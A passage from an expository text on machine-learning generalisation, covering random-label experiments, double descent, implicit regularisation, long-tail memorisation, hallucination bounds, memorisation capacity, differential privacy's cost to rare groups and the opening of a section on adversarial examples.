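Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The best weight decay rose with the size of the model and fell as the amount of text grew. Stronger decay did not help when they further trained an existing three-billion-parameter model on four billion tokens of mathematical text, although an ensemble of eight such models scored five percentage points higher than one. The student model, trained on 200 million real tokens and up to ten billion generated by the ensemble, did best with the ordinary weight decay of 0.1.

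## Image classifiers that fit every training label and still predict well

Image classifiers, like the language models above, often train on the same examples many times, and some end up with no training errors. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that reached this point and still predicted well on new pictures. This contradicts Loukides's first claim, that such a classifier must always do poorly on new pictures, although he cited their work in support of it.

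### True labels and random labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Each is 32 pixels square and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships or trucks. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on it, each with at least 24 parameters for every training picture. They trained each network with and without weight decay. For two of the networks they also tried *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the pictures, in this case random crops. Finally, they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the networks again without regularisation.

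The table gives the share of test pictures, in percent, that each network classified correctly. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| Network | Crops and weight decay | Crops only | Weight decay only | Neither | Neither, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.1 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 9.8 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | – | – | 83.0 | 82.0 | 10.1 |
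| Small AlexNet | 81.2 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 76.1 | 9.9 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.4 | 52.4 | 10.5 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.4 | 50.5 | 10.6 |

Without crops or weight decay, all five networks reached 100% accuracy on the true training labels. The small Inception network still classified 85.8% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With crops, it again had no training errors and scored 89.3% on the new pictures. Fitting every training label therefore does not always make a network predict poorly.

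On random labels, three of the networks again reached 100% training accuracy, and the other two reached 99.8% and 99.3%. Their test accuracy was no better than guessing, because the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. These networks fit Loukides's description of a system that has memorised its examples and can do nothing else well. But the same Inception network, with the same training accuracy, had a test accuracy of 9.8% after training on random labels and 85.8% after training on true ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of either high or low test accuracy.

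When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks learned what they could from the correct labels and memorised the rest.

Weight decay made little difference on CIFAR-10, changing test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 percentage points. For the Inception network, the change was about the size of the chance error from testing on 10,000 pictures. Random crops added three to four points, probably because they train the network to give an object the same label when it shifts slightly. The choice of network mattered most. Inception and AlexNet, which apply the same small filters all over the picture, did far better than the plain networks, even though the plain networks fitted the training labels just as well.

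Regularisation helped much more on ImageNet. A larger Inception network without any regularisation got 99.5% of the training labels and 59.8% of the test labels right. Adding weight decay, a form of deliberate underfitting, lowered its training accuracy to 90.6% and raised its test accuracy to 67.2%. With data augmentation and dropout as well, test accuracy was 77.8%. Even the network without regularisation was right about 600 times as often as random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

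### Regular examples before noisy ones

In 2017, Devansh Arpit and others reported that networks learn regular examples before noisy ones. If some training labels are wrong, a network first learns the patterns that many pictures share, and its accuracy on new pictures rises. Memorising the wrong labels takes longer and can reduce that accuracy.

The early-stopping formula for linear regression suggests why, because training closes the remaining gap faster for features that appear in more examples. Suppose one feature appears in 5,000 cat pictures and another appears only in a single mislabelled picture. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap for the common feature, 99% of the original gap is closed after 44 steps. For the rare feature, each step closes 0.002% of the remaining gap, so closing half the original gap takes about 35,000 steps. This calculation treats the two features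 as independent and fixed, whereas a network's internal features change during training.

Zhang and colleagues' unregularised ImageNet network behaved similarly. Its test accuracy reached 63.2% during training and then fell to 59.8%, so stopping early could have gained about three points. This estimate is slightly optimistic because they used the test images to find the best stopping point. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from stopping early.

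### Double descent

As a model gets larger, its error on new data can fall, then rise as the model comes close to fitting every training example, and then fall again. The error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model can just fit all its training examples. Mikhail Belkin and others named this pattern *double descent* in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it to a paper from 1989.

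Preetum Nakkiran and others then looked for double descent in modern networks, sometimes after mislabeling a share of the training examples. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), they found that the peak was most prominent with added wrong labels and less pronounced with early stopping. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) adds that, in their experiments, the peak grew with the share of wrong labels.

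*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports similar results from later tests of five-layer networks on CIFAR-10. A peak appeared even with the original labels, perhaps because some of those are wrong. Adding 10% and then 20% label noise made the peak higher and moved it towards larger networks, as we would expect if fitting more wrong labels takes more parameters.

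Error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tested this with ResNet18, a standard image network. When more than about 2.5% of the labels were noisy, the effect was strong in networks of the usual width or wider. Below that level it did not appear at any width.

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measures bias and variance separately to explain the role of label noise. As networks grew, the bias fell steadily, while the variance rose and then fell. With clean labels, the variance was usually too small to outweigh the falling bias, so larger networks did better. Label noise increased the variance enough to produce a peak in test error.

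### A regression with 100 examples

Linear regression has the same peak, and there we can calculate its height. Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, each with p independent inputs drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The label is the sum of the inputs times their true weights, β, plus noise with variance 1. As long as p is below n − 1, least squares adds an average variance of

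p / (n − p − 1)

to the error on a new example. If p is above n + 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training examples exactly. Choosing the set with the smallest sum of squares gives a variance of

n / (p − n − 1)

and a squared bias of ‖β‖² × (1 − n/p), where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true weights.

In the table below, ‖β‖² is 1 and all p inputs affect the label. The errors exclude the noise in the new label. The last column gives the approximate error with the best ridge penalty, which for these values is λ = p.

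| Inputs p | Variance | Squared bias | Total | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The variance is so large near p = 100 because the examples determine some combinations of weights very poorly, as with the difference between the weights on "unclaimed" and "prize". With 20 inputs, every combination of inputs varies substantially in the training data, but with 90, some combination almost always varies very little, and least squares fits the noise by giving the inputs in that combination very large weights. At p = 100, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, so least squares gives that set, however large the weights are. With 1,000 inputs, many sets of weights fit the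 data exactly, and the smallest spreads the noise over many small weights.

The error is still high after its second fall. A hundred examples give no information about 900 of the 1,000 directions in which the weights could point, and the smallest fit is zero in all 900, so on average it misses nine tenths of ‖β‖². The total error of 1.01 is four times the error with 20 inputs and slightly worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero for every example. If ‖β‖² were 10, the total would be 9.11.

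The formulas also show that more data can make predictions worse. With 90 inputs, the total error rises from 1.52 with 45 examples to 9.0 with 80, because the number of examples is then close to the number of inputs. It falls to 0.83 with 200 examples. Nakkiran and others similarly found that networks trained on less data sometimes did better, though not with early stopping.

Large models are more likely to predict well when some inputs are much more informative than others. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of degree 5 did well, one of degree 20 swung wildly between the points, and one of degree 50 did better than degree 20. They conclude that we can get a good model "for free", without searching for the best degree. But degree 20 is easy to beat, and their conclusion would hold only if degree 50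 did as well as degree 5.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, make a more careful version of this argument. They tested polynomials on three curves. With fewer parameters than examples, the error depended heavily on the exact number of parameters. With many more parameters than examples, any large number worked about equally well, although the error then depended on how strongly the setup favoured low-degree terms. They see this as a reason to choose large models when training is too expensive to repeat.

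### Why training finds the smallest exact fit

In linear regression, ordinary training finds the smallest exact fit without an added penalty on large weights. It uses *gradient descent*, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training loss. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a label of 5. The weights (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly. Training starts from (0, 0), and each step adds a multiple of the example's inputs, so the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and towards (1, 2). The squared weights add up to 5 for (1, 2), compared with 25 for (5, 0) and 10 for (−1, 3).

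The same holds for any number of examples. Training that starts from zero weights only adds multiples of the training inputs, so the final weights w are a combination of those inputs. Any other exact fit equals w + u, where u has no effect on any training prediction. This means u is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w. The squared weights of the other fit then sum to ‖w‖² + ‖u‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

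This preference is usually called *implicit regularisation*, because it comes from the training method rather than an added penalty. It constrains the function the model computes without requiring any loss of accuracy on the training data.

An example with emails shows how that can help. Suppose readers rated two emails 3 and 0 for how much they resembled spam. Both contain the word "prize", and each also contains a surname found in no other email. If w is the weight on "prize", an exact fit must give the surnames weights of 3 − w and −w. The sum of the squared weights is then

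w² + (3 − w)² + (0 − w)².

The last two terms are the squared errors of a model that uses only the word "prize", and the first term is a ridge penalty with λ = 1. Minimising the sum gives w = 1, so the surnames get weights of 2 and −1. For a new email that contains "prize" and neither surname, this exact fit gives the same prediction as a ridge regression that uses only "prize" and fits neither training email exactly. The surname weights fit the noise and affect only emails that mention those names.

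Many weak inputs can serve the same purpose as the surnames if their values look almost unrelated from one example to the next. The smallest exact fit then has a simple part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that fits the noise but hardly affects predictions on new examples. In the regression with equally strong inputs, the exact fits did not split into these two parts, so they predicted new examples badly.

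The argument about perpendicular directions does not hold in general for neural networks, because their predictions are not a weighted sum of fixed inputs. Even where the proof applies, a small norm is a poor guide to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used a linear model on transformed pictures to fit MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The exact fit with the smallest norm had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they processed the pictures with a filter that picks out edges and textures, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%.

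Gradient descent may not be essential to good prediction. Wilson points to experiments in which researchers drew a network's weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks predicted about as well as trained ones. He suggests that among the weights that fit the data in a large network, those that predict well vastly outnumber those that predict badly.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

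Researchers often call an exact fit to noisy data "overfitting" even when it does no harm. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, prefer the term "benign interpolation" because most people take overfitting to mean that predictions get worse. Lavie and colleagues describe a common division of exact fits into three types, which still uses the word "overfitting".

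- In *benign* overfitting, the model fits the noise exactly but is right almost everywhere else, as in the example with surnames. With more data, its error approaches the Bayes error.
- In *tempered* overfitting, the model is roughly right, but fitting the noise clearly costs some accuracy. Copying the label of the closest stored email is an example, since even unlimited data would not bring its error on the contentious newsletter down to the minimum.
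- In *catastrophic* overfitting, the model fits its training data exactly and is wrong nearly everywhere else. This happens at the peak of double descent.

The CIFAR-10 networks that fitted partly random labels look tempered, since their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) says that practical cases often fall between benign and harmful, but much closer to benign. It also separates the question of how harmful fitting noise is from double descent, which it says researchers mostly understand. Predicting when fitting noise will be harmless is still an open problem outside simple models.

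### Penalties that remove the peak, and penalties below zero

In the regression table, the best ridge penalty removes the peak, so the error rises smoothly with the number of inputs. At p = 90, it cuts the total error from 10 to about 0.6. The best penalty is different for each p, and an office would have to choose it by cross-validation.

A penalty can also remove the peak when a model is fitted to real measurements. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature from a small number of sensors. Their model described each map as a mixture of 100 patterns, and without a penalty the error could rise sharply when the number of sensors was close to 100. They tried 16 combinations of sensor placement, noise, type of signal and method, and a form of ridge regression removed the peak in every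 case. There was also no peak when the measurements contained no noise and nothing outside the 100 patterns, because the fit had nothing to amplify.

These results help explain why double descent is rare in practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that most developers already use early stopping or other regularisation, and that studies of how language and image models improve with size generally show no peak in test error.

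But the best penalty to add can be zero or negative. In the spam example, the surnames already acted as a penalty of 1 on the word "prize". Suppose the true weight of "prize" and the noise variance are both 1. With two training emails, the best total penalty is then 1, as in the hand calculation for ridge regression, so the best penalty to add is zero. If the surname inputs have the value √3 instead of 1, they act as a penalty of 3, which is too strong. The expected squared error of the weight rises from 0.33 to 0.44, and adding a penalty of −2 would bring it back to 0.33.

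Dmitry Kobak and others showed in 2020 that the best ridge penalty can be zero or negative for real data with many more inputs than examples. In such data, many weak inputs together can shrink the coefficients of the strong inputs enough, or even too much, without any penalty. Hoerl and Kennard's proof that some positive penalty always helps does not cover such data.

For Zhang and colleagues' linear models, adding a penalty to the exact fit did not improve it on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the best model's test error from 17% to 15%.

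### Does the older theory already explain this?

Zhang and colleagues argued that networks like theirs require a new theory of generalisation. A network that can fit 50,000 random labels is far too flexible for guarantees based on the VC dimension. Zhang and colleagues also proved that even a two-layer network with about 103,000 weights could fit any labelling of the CIFAR-10 training pictures.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts the theorems. The theorems guarantee good results for a limited set of rules, but they don't cover a specific model from a much larger set or explain why such a model succeeds. Noisy labels make the problem worse. If a share q of the labels is unpredictable, an exact fit has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, however much data there is. A theory that works by bounding the gap between the two errors therefore cannot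 give a useful answer here.

Wilson replies that researchers have had a suitable theory for decades. Before training, we give each possible rule a weight P, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that training finds then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If rules with shorter descriptions get larger weights, ln(1/P) is about 0.69 times the length of the rule's description in bits. The bound depends on the rule that training found, not on how many other rules the model could have represented.

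If a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and we can compress it to 10,000 bits, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most 26%. A network that fits 50,000 random labels must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, which pushes the bound above 100% and makes it useless. The bound can therefore differ between two networks with the same training error. A useful bound requires strong compression, since the small Inception network's parameters ordinarily take up 53 million bits. Wilson cites a more refined bound of this kind that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

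Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds can be informative, but they don't think the bounds explain why these classifiers predict well. A bound is tight only if the models that fit the data are also easy to compress, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are. The length of a description also depends on the language used to write it. They object in particular to calling the preference for short descriptions "Occam's razor". The older theory proves that a small set of rules generalises reliably, whether or not the individual rules are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule.

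Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wilson's bound is valid for any language chosen in advance, so a developer can use it on a finished network without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound doesn't explain why training on photographs produces networks that compress well. Goldblum and colleagues' finding that real datasets are compressible is part of the answer, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think this finding also needs explaining. They consider whether the world is simple, whether people collect data in ways that create simple patterns, and whether the assumption of simplicity holds only for particular tasks, but they don't settle on any of these.

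The bound is also weak for networks that memorise noise. If 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random, a network that fits them all must store at least 68,000 bits about which labels are wrong and how. The bound then can't guarantee an error below 69%, even if the network's actual error on new pictures is much lower.

A third view is that researchers have been measuring complexity badly. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters CIFAR-10 networks effectively use to predict on new images, and finds that larger networks do not necessarily use more. If we rank networks by that number instead of their size, double descent no longer conflicts with the older view that error first falls and then rises with complexity. Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude from such work that researchers should stop treating double descent as a separate puzzle and use it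 to test general theories of how networks learn.

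## Rare facts and rare kinds of image: where holding back costs accuracy

The CIFAR-10 networks fitted every training label and still predicted well, but that doesn't show they needed to fit them all. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model does need to on *long-tailed* data, in which many kinds of example are each rare but together make up a large share of the whole. Photographs of birds are like this because there are many species, and each can appear close up, in foliage or against the sky.

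### Ten thousand pictures and two thousand rare kinds

Suppose a classifier trains on 10,000 pictures. Common kinds make up 80% of all pictures, and 2,000 rare kinds make up the rest, each being one picture in 10,000. All pictures of a kind have the same correct label, and knowing about other kinds doesn't help predict the label of a rare one.

The training set contains one picture of each rare kind on average, but the number varies by chance. A given kind is missing with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 36.8%. It appears exactly once with probability 10,000 × (1/10,000) × (1 − 1/10,000)^9,999, which is also 36.8%.

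| Times seen in training | Share of the rare kinds | Number of kinds | Share of new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.8% | 736 | 7.4% |
| Once | 36.8% | 736 | 7.4% |
| Twice or more | 26.4% | 528 | 5.3% |

No classifier can do better than guess on the kinds it has never seen, so they put 7.4 points of accuracy at risk however it trains. The kinds it has seen once put another 7.4 points at risk, but the classifier can save those by storing 736 labels. If it refuses to fit the single pictures, its training error is 7.4% and it has to guess on those kinds too. (With ten equally likely labels, a tenth of the guesses are right, so each loss is 6.6 points.)

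Some single pictures are not worth fitting. Suppose we replace 1,000 of the common training pictures with ones so unusual that nothing like them will turn up again. The training set now has 1,736 single pictures, and fitting the 1,000 new ones gains nothing. But we can't tell from one picture how common its kind is, just as we couldn't tell from 45 at-bats whether a .400 start came from a player like Clemente. To be sure of saving the 7.4 points, we have to fit all 1,736.

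Feldman's theorem puts a price on each single example that a learner gets wrong. When the labels are correct,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared once in the training data. The lowest achievable error is the best that any learner could do with a sample of that size, so it includes the unavoidable guesses on unseen kinds. In the example with oddities, τ is (736/1,736) × (1/10,000), or 0.42/10,000. Feldman also calculates it for a *Zipf distribution*, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are single. A learner that does not fit them adds about seven points to a lowest achievable error of 15%.

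Holding back loses much accuracy only if some kinds of picture have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If the rare fifth of the pictures came from 20 million kinds instead of 2,000, each kind would account for one picture in 100 million. Nearly every rare picture in the training set would then be the only one of its kind, but fitting all 2,000 or so would raise accuracy by only about 0.002 percentage points.

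### Wrong labels and similar examples

Fitting the label on a single example is still the best choice when the label may be wrong, as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. The expected gain shrinks as the doubt grows. Fitting a wrong label is not the best choice when the example resembles many others, because their labels are evidence of the mistake. The Hargreaves email is such a case if the office has hundreds of similar emails marked as legitimate.

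For pictures, Feldman also has to assume that storing one picture's label changes the model's predictions for other pictures of the same kind. This is clearly true of a classifier that copies the label of the closest stored picture, at least when pictures of the same kind lie close together. He proves it for some linear classifiers and considers it likely for neural networks. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far these results extend to more typical datasets.

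A 2017 study by Arpit and others concluded that learning does not require memorisation, because some forms of regularisation made their networks worse at fitting random labels without much reducing test accuracy on true ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly. Only two methods held training accuracy to about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

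### Which pictures do networks memorise?

Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as

P(a model trained with the example predicts its label) − P(a model trained without it does).

A network has not memorised a picture that it would have classified correctly without training on it. The average memorisation score over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a negligible difference in sample size. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

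Retraining a network many times without each of 50,000 pictures would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the training set. For any one picture, about 2,800 networks had trained on it and 1,200 had not. The picture's score is the share of the first group that predicts its label minus the share of the second, so 95% and 15% would give 0.8. They did the same with 2,000 networks on ImageNet.

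About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The high-scoring pictures included unusual examples of their class, but also ambiguous and mislabelled ones, as Feldman's argument predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also used the same networks to find pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which training on a memorised picture raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 points. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of those test pictures appeared in only one pair. Removing the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of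 the overall drop.

Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. When the influence was above 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had a smaller influence, and most of those contained pictures that looked alike but didn't come from the same series. MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples, had only 35 pairs.

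Removing a picture is also a bigger change than not fitting its label, because the network then can't learn any visual features from it. The experiment therefore measures the value of having the rare pictures, and fitting them less closely may reduce accuracy by less. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

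### Birthdays that appear once

Language models have to learn many facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. When a model doesn't know such a fact, it may *hallucinate*, which means producing a plausible but false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often this happens in a *base model*, which has been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet to act as an assistant.

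The bound uses the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. In the picture example, 736 of the 10,000 training pictures (7.4%) were the only one of their kind, and unseen kinds also made up 7.4% of new pictures. These shares match because their expected values are almost the same. If q is the frequency of each kind and n is the number of training examples, the expected share of single examples is Σq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected share of new examples from unseen kinds is Σq(1 − q)ⁿ. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating the unseen share, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

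Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then be about people whose birthday is missing from the training text. A base model that imitates the source will state birthdays for these people about as often as the source does, and each guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect such a model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

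The exact bound is a little weaker. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share seen once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18.0% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for one million. For 10,000 examples the bound is below zero and therefore useless.

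To find δ, we add up the model's probabilities for all the answers it rates above 1/m, then compare that total with the total probability of the same answers in the source. If the totals are 70% and 75%, δ is five percentage points. A base model should have a small δ. If δ were large, making all of these answers somewhat more or less likely would lower the loss, and training would usually have made that change already. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4 fit this account, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

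The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and only one way to write that answer. It assumes, too, that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more false answers when the text has errors or states facts in several ways. Real facts may be easier to guess than random ones, since a person's name, for example, often gives a clue to their nationality.

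### Answering "I don't know"

A model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound because the system is badly calibrated as an imitation of the text. The bound therefore does not show that a finished assistant must hallucinate.

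"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the persistence of hallucinations partly on the way developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. The paper proposes telling the model that a wrong answer loses, for example, nine points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right, and guessing a birthday at random loses about nine points on average.

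*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, again attributes hallucinations to both imitation and accuracy-based testing. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable. If only false answers count as errors, Loukides's second claim can therefore be true of a model that has to answer every question and false of one that may abstain.

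The bound does not explain some well-known hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version that did not cover questions or abstentions. Its analysis gave no statistical reason for false answers about facts that tend to appear several times, such as the titles of books and articles, although models were notorious for inventing references. Those errors must have other causes, such as a model that fits the facts poorly.

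*Innovation* (2026) objects that the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen facts, unless we assume something about how regularly probability is spread over those facts. The claim that some hallucinations occur is also weaker than the claim that they occur at a particular rate, and the two need different conditions. Simulations give the rate some support. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns varied the share of novel facts in the training data and found that hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala had predicted.

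### How many facts fit in a model

To answer correctly about a fact it has seen once, a model also needs room to store it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training models on random data, which a model can learn only by memorising. They trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. As the datasets grew, the amount stored by GPT-type models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

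At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. One birthday among 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so the model could hold some 420 million birthdays if it stored nothing else and needed no space to link dates to names. A real model also has to store grammar and other information. Morris and colleagues found that when the training data exceeded the models' capacity, the models began to generalise and memorised less about particular examples.

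Other experiments give figures lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. It also cites a calculation by Lu and others that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 bits per parameter in models trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of weights added to existing language models. It reports 2.00 bits per added parameter for one of them, which may be below its true capacity because training was short. Capacity evidently depends on the model, the data and the length of training, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply to every model. More capacity also doesn't help a model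 recall a birthday that is missing from its training text.

### Why privacy costs most on rare groups

Memorising single examples is a problem when they are medical records or private messages. *Differential privacy* limits the influence of any one example. Changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual method for neural networks calculates a separate adjustment to the weights for each example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. If 500 pictures push a weight in the same direction, their combined effect is large compared with the noise, but the effect of a single picture may not be.

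Feldman's argument gives a limit on what a private model can learn from rare examples. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels, and a kind of image appears only once in the training data, with no other example helping to predict its label. Without that example, the model predicts the label with probability 1/10. Training on it can raise this probability to at most about e^ε/10, or 27% for ε = 1. In the picture example, accuracy on kinds seen once would then fall from 100% to at most 27%, lowering overall accuracy by at least 5.4 points. For kinds seen twice the limit is e²/10, or 74%, and for kinds seen three or more times the calculation gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

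A small group can therefore lose more accuracy than a large one even when both are equally hard to classify. Feldman considers two groups, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000, each containing 5,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. With ten classes and an ε of about 1.8, differential privacy lowers accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and at least 3.5 for the smaller.

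Experiments from the same period support this. Feldman cites a study by Papernot and others in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a more varied set of photographed house numbers. According to *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026), Bagdasaryan and others showed in 2019 that private training disproportionately lowers accuracy for underrepresented groups.

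Recent theory mostly supports this. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that private training harms rare examples more than typical ones, and that the harm shrinks as ε grows. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal losses across groups to the amount of data for each group, the strength of its distinguishing features, and clipping, which cuts down large adjustments to the model. Developers can partly control clipping. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the cut-off, so that training does not shrink the adjustments from small or easily confused groups too far, and reports significantly better accuracy on the worst-performing class.

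The pattern has exceptions. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested methods that replace private records with artificial ones. Privacy had no visible effect on one simple method, probably because that method's other errors were larger. But when the researchers modelled each group separately, strong privacy put the minority group at a disadvantage if the groups differed in size. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* concludes that privacy can widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the data.

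Feldman suggests that developers could use weaker privacy protection for the groups that lose the most accuracy, if the gain justifies the added risk. That risk may be highest for the same groups. In 2021, Chang and Shokri found that attackers can more easily discover whether a person's record was in the training data if that person belongs to a minority.

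## Two concentric spheres: how a tiny error rate leaves errors near almost every input

The rare pictures in the last section lower a classifier's accuracy because some of them appear in every test. A model can also make mistakes so rare that none appear in a test of practical size, yet the inputs that cause them may be very close to inputs the model gets right. In 2014, Christian Szegedy and others reported that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate image classifiers give wrong answers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong.

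Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) suggested in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that nearby errors could follow from two ordinary facts: the inputs have many dimensions, and the error rate is small but above zero. Many early explanations had blamed a flaw in the networks or their training. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested their idea on an artificial problem whose geometry they knew exactly.

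### Twenty million random points without an error

Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie in random directions at a distance of exactly 1 from the centre and the other half at 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. The Bayes error is zero because the distance determines the label. A rule that puts the boundary at 1.15 never makes a mistake, and it still gives the right answer if someone moves the point by less than 0.15.

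Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, using each point once. They then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes. If its error rate on one of the spheres were three in ten million, it would have had only a 5% chance of making no mistakes on the test points from that sphere.

Next they searched for errors directly. The search starts at a random point, calculates which small movement would raise the network's loss, moves the point that way and then pulls it back onto its sphere. It repeats this up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error. Because every step ends with the point back on its original sphere, its correct label stays the same.

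On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, about seven times the average distance to an error.

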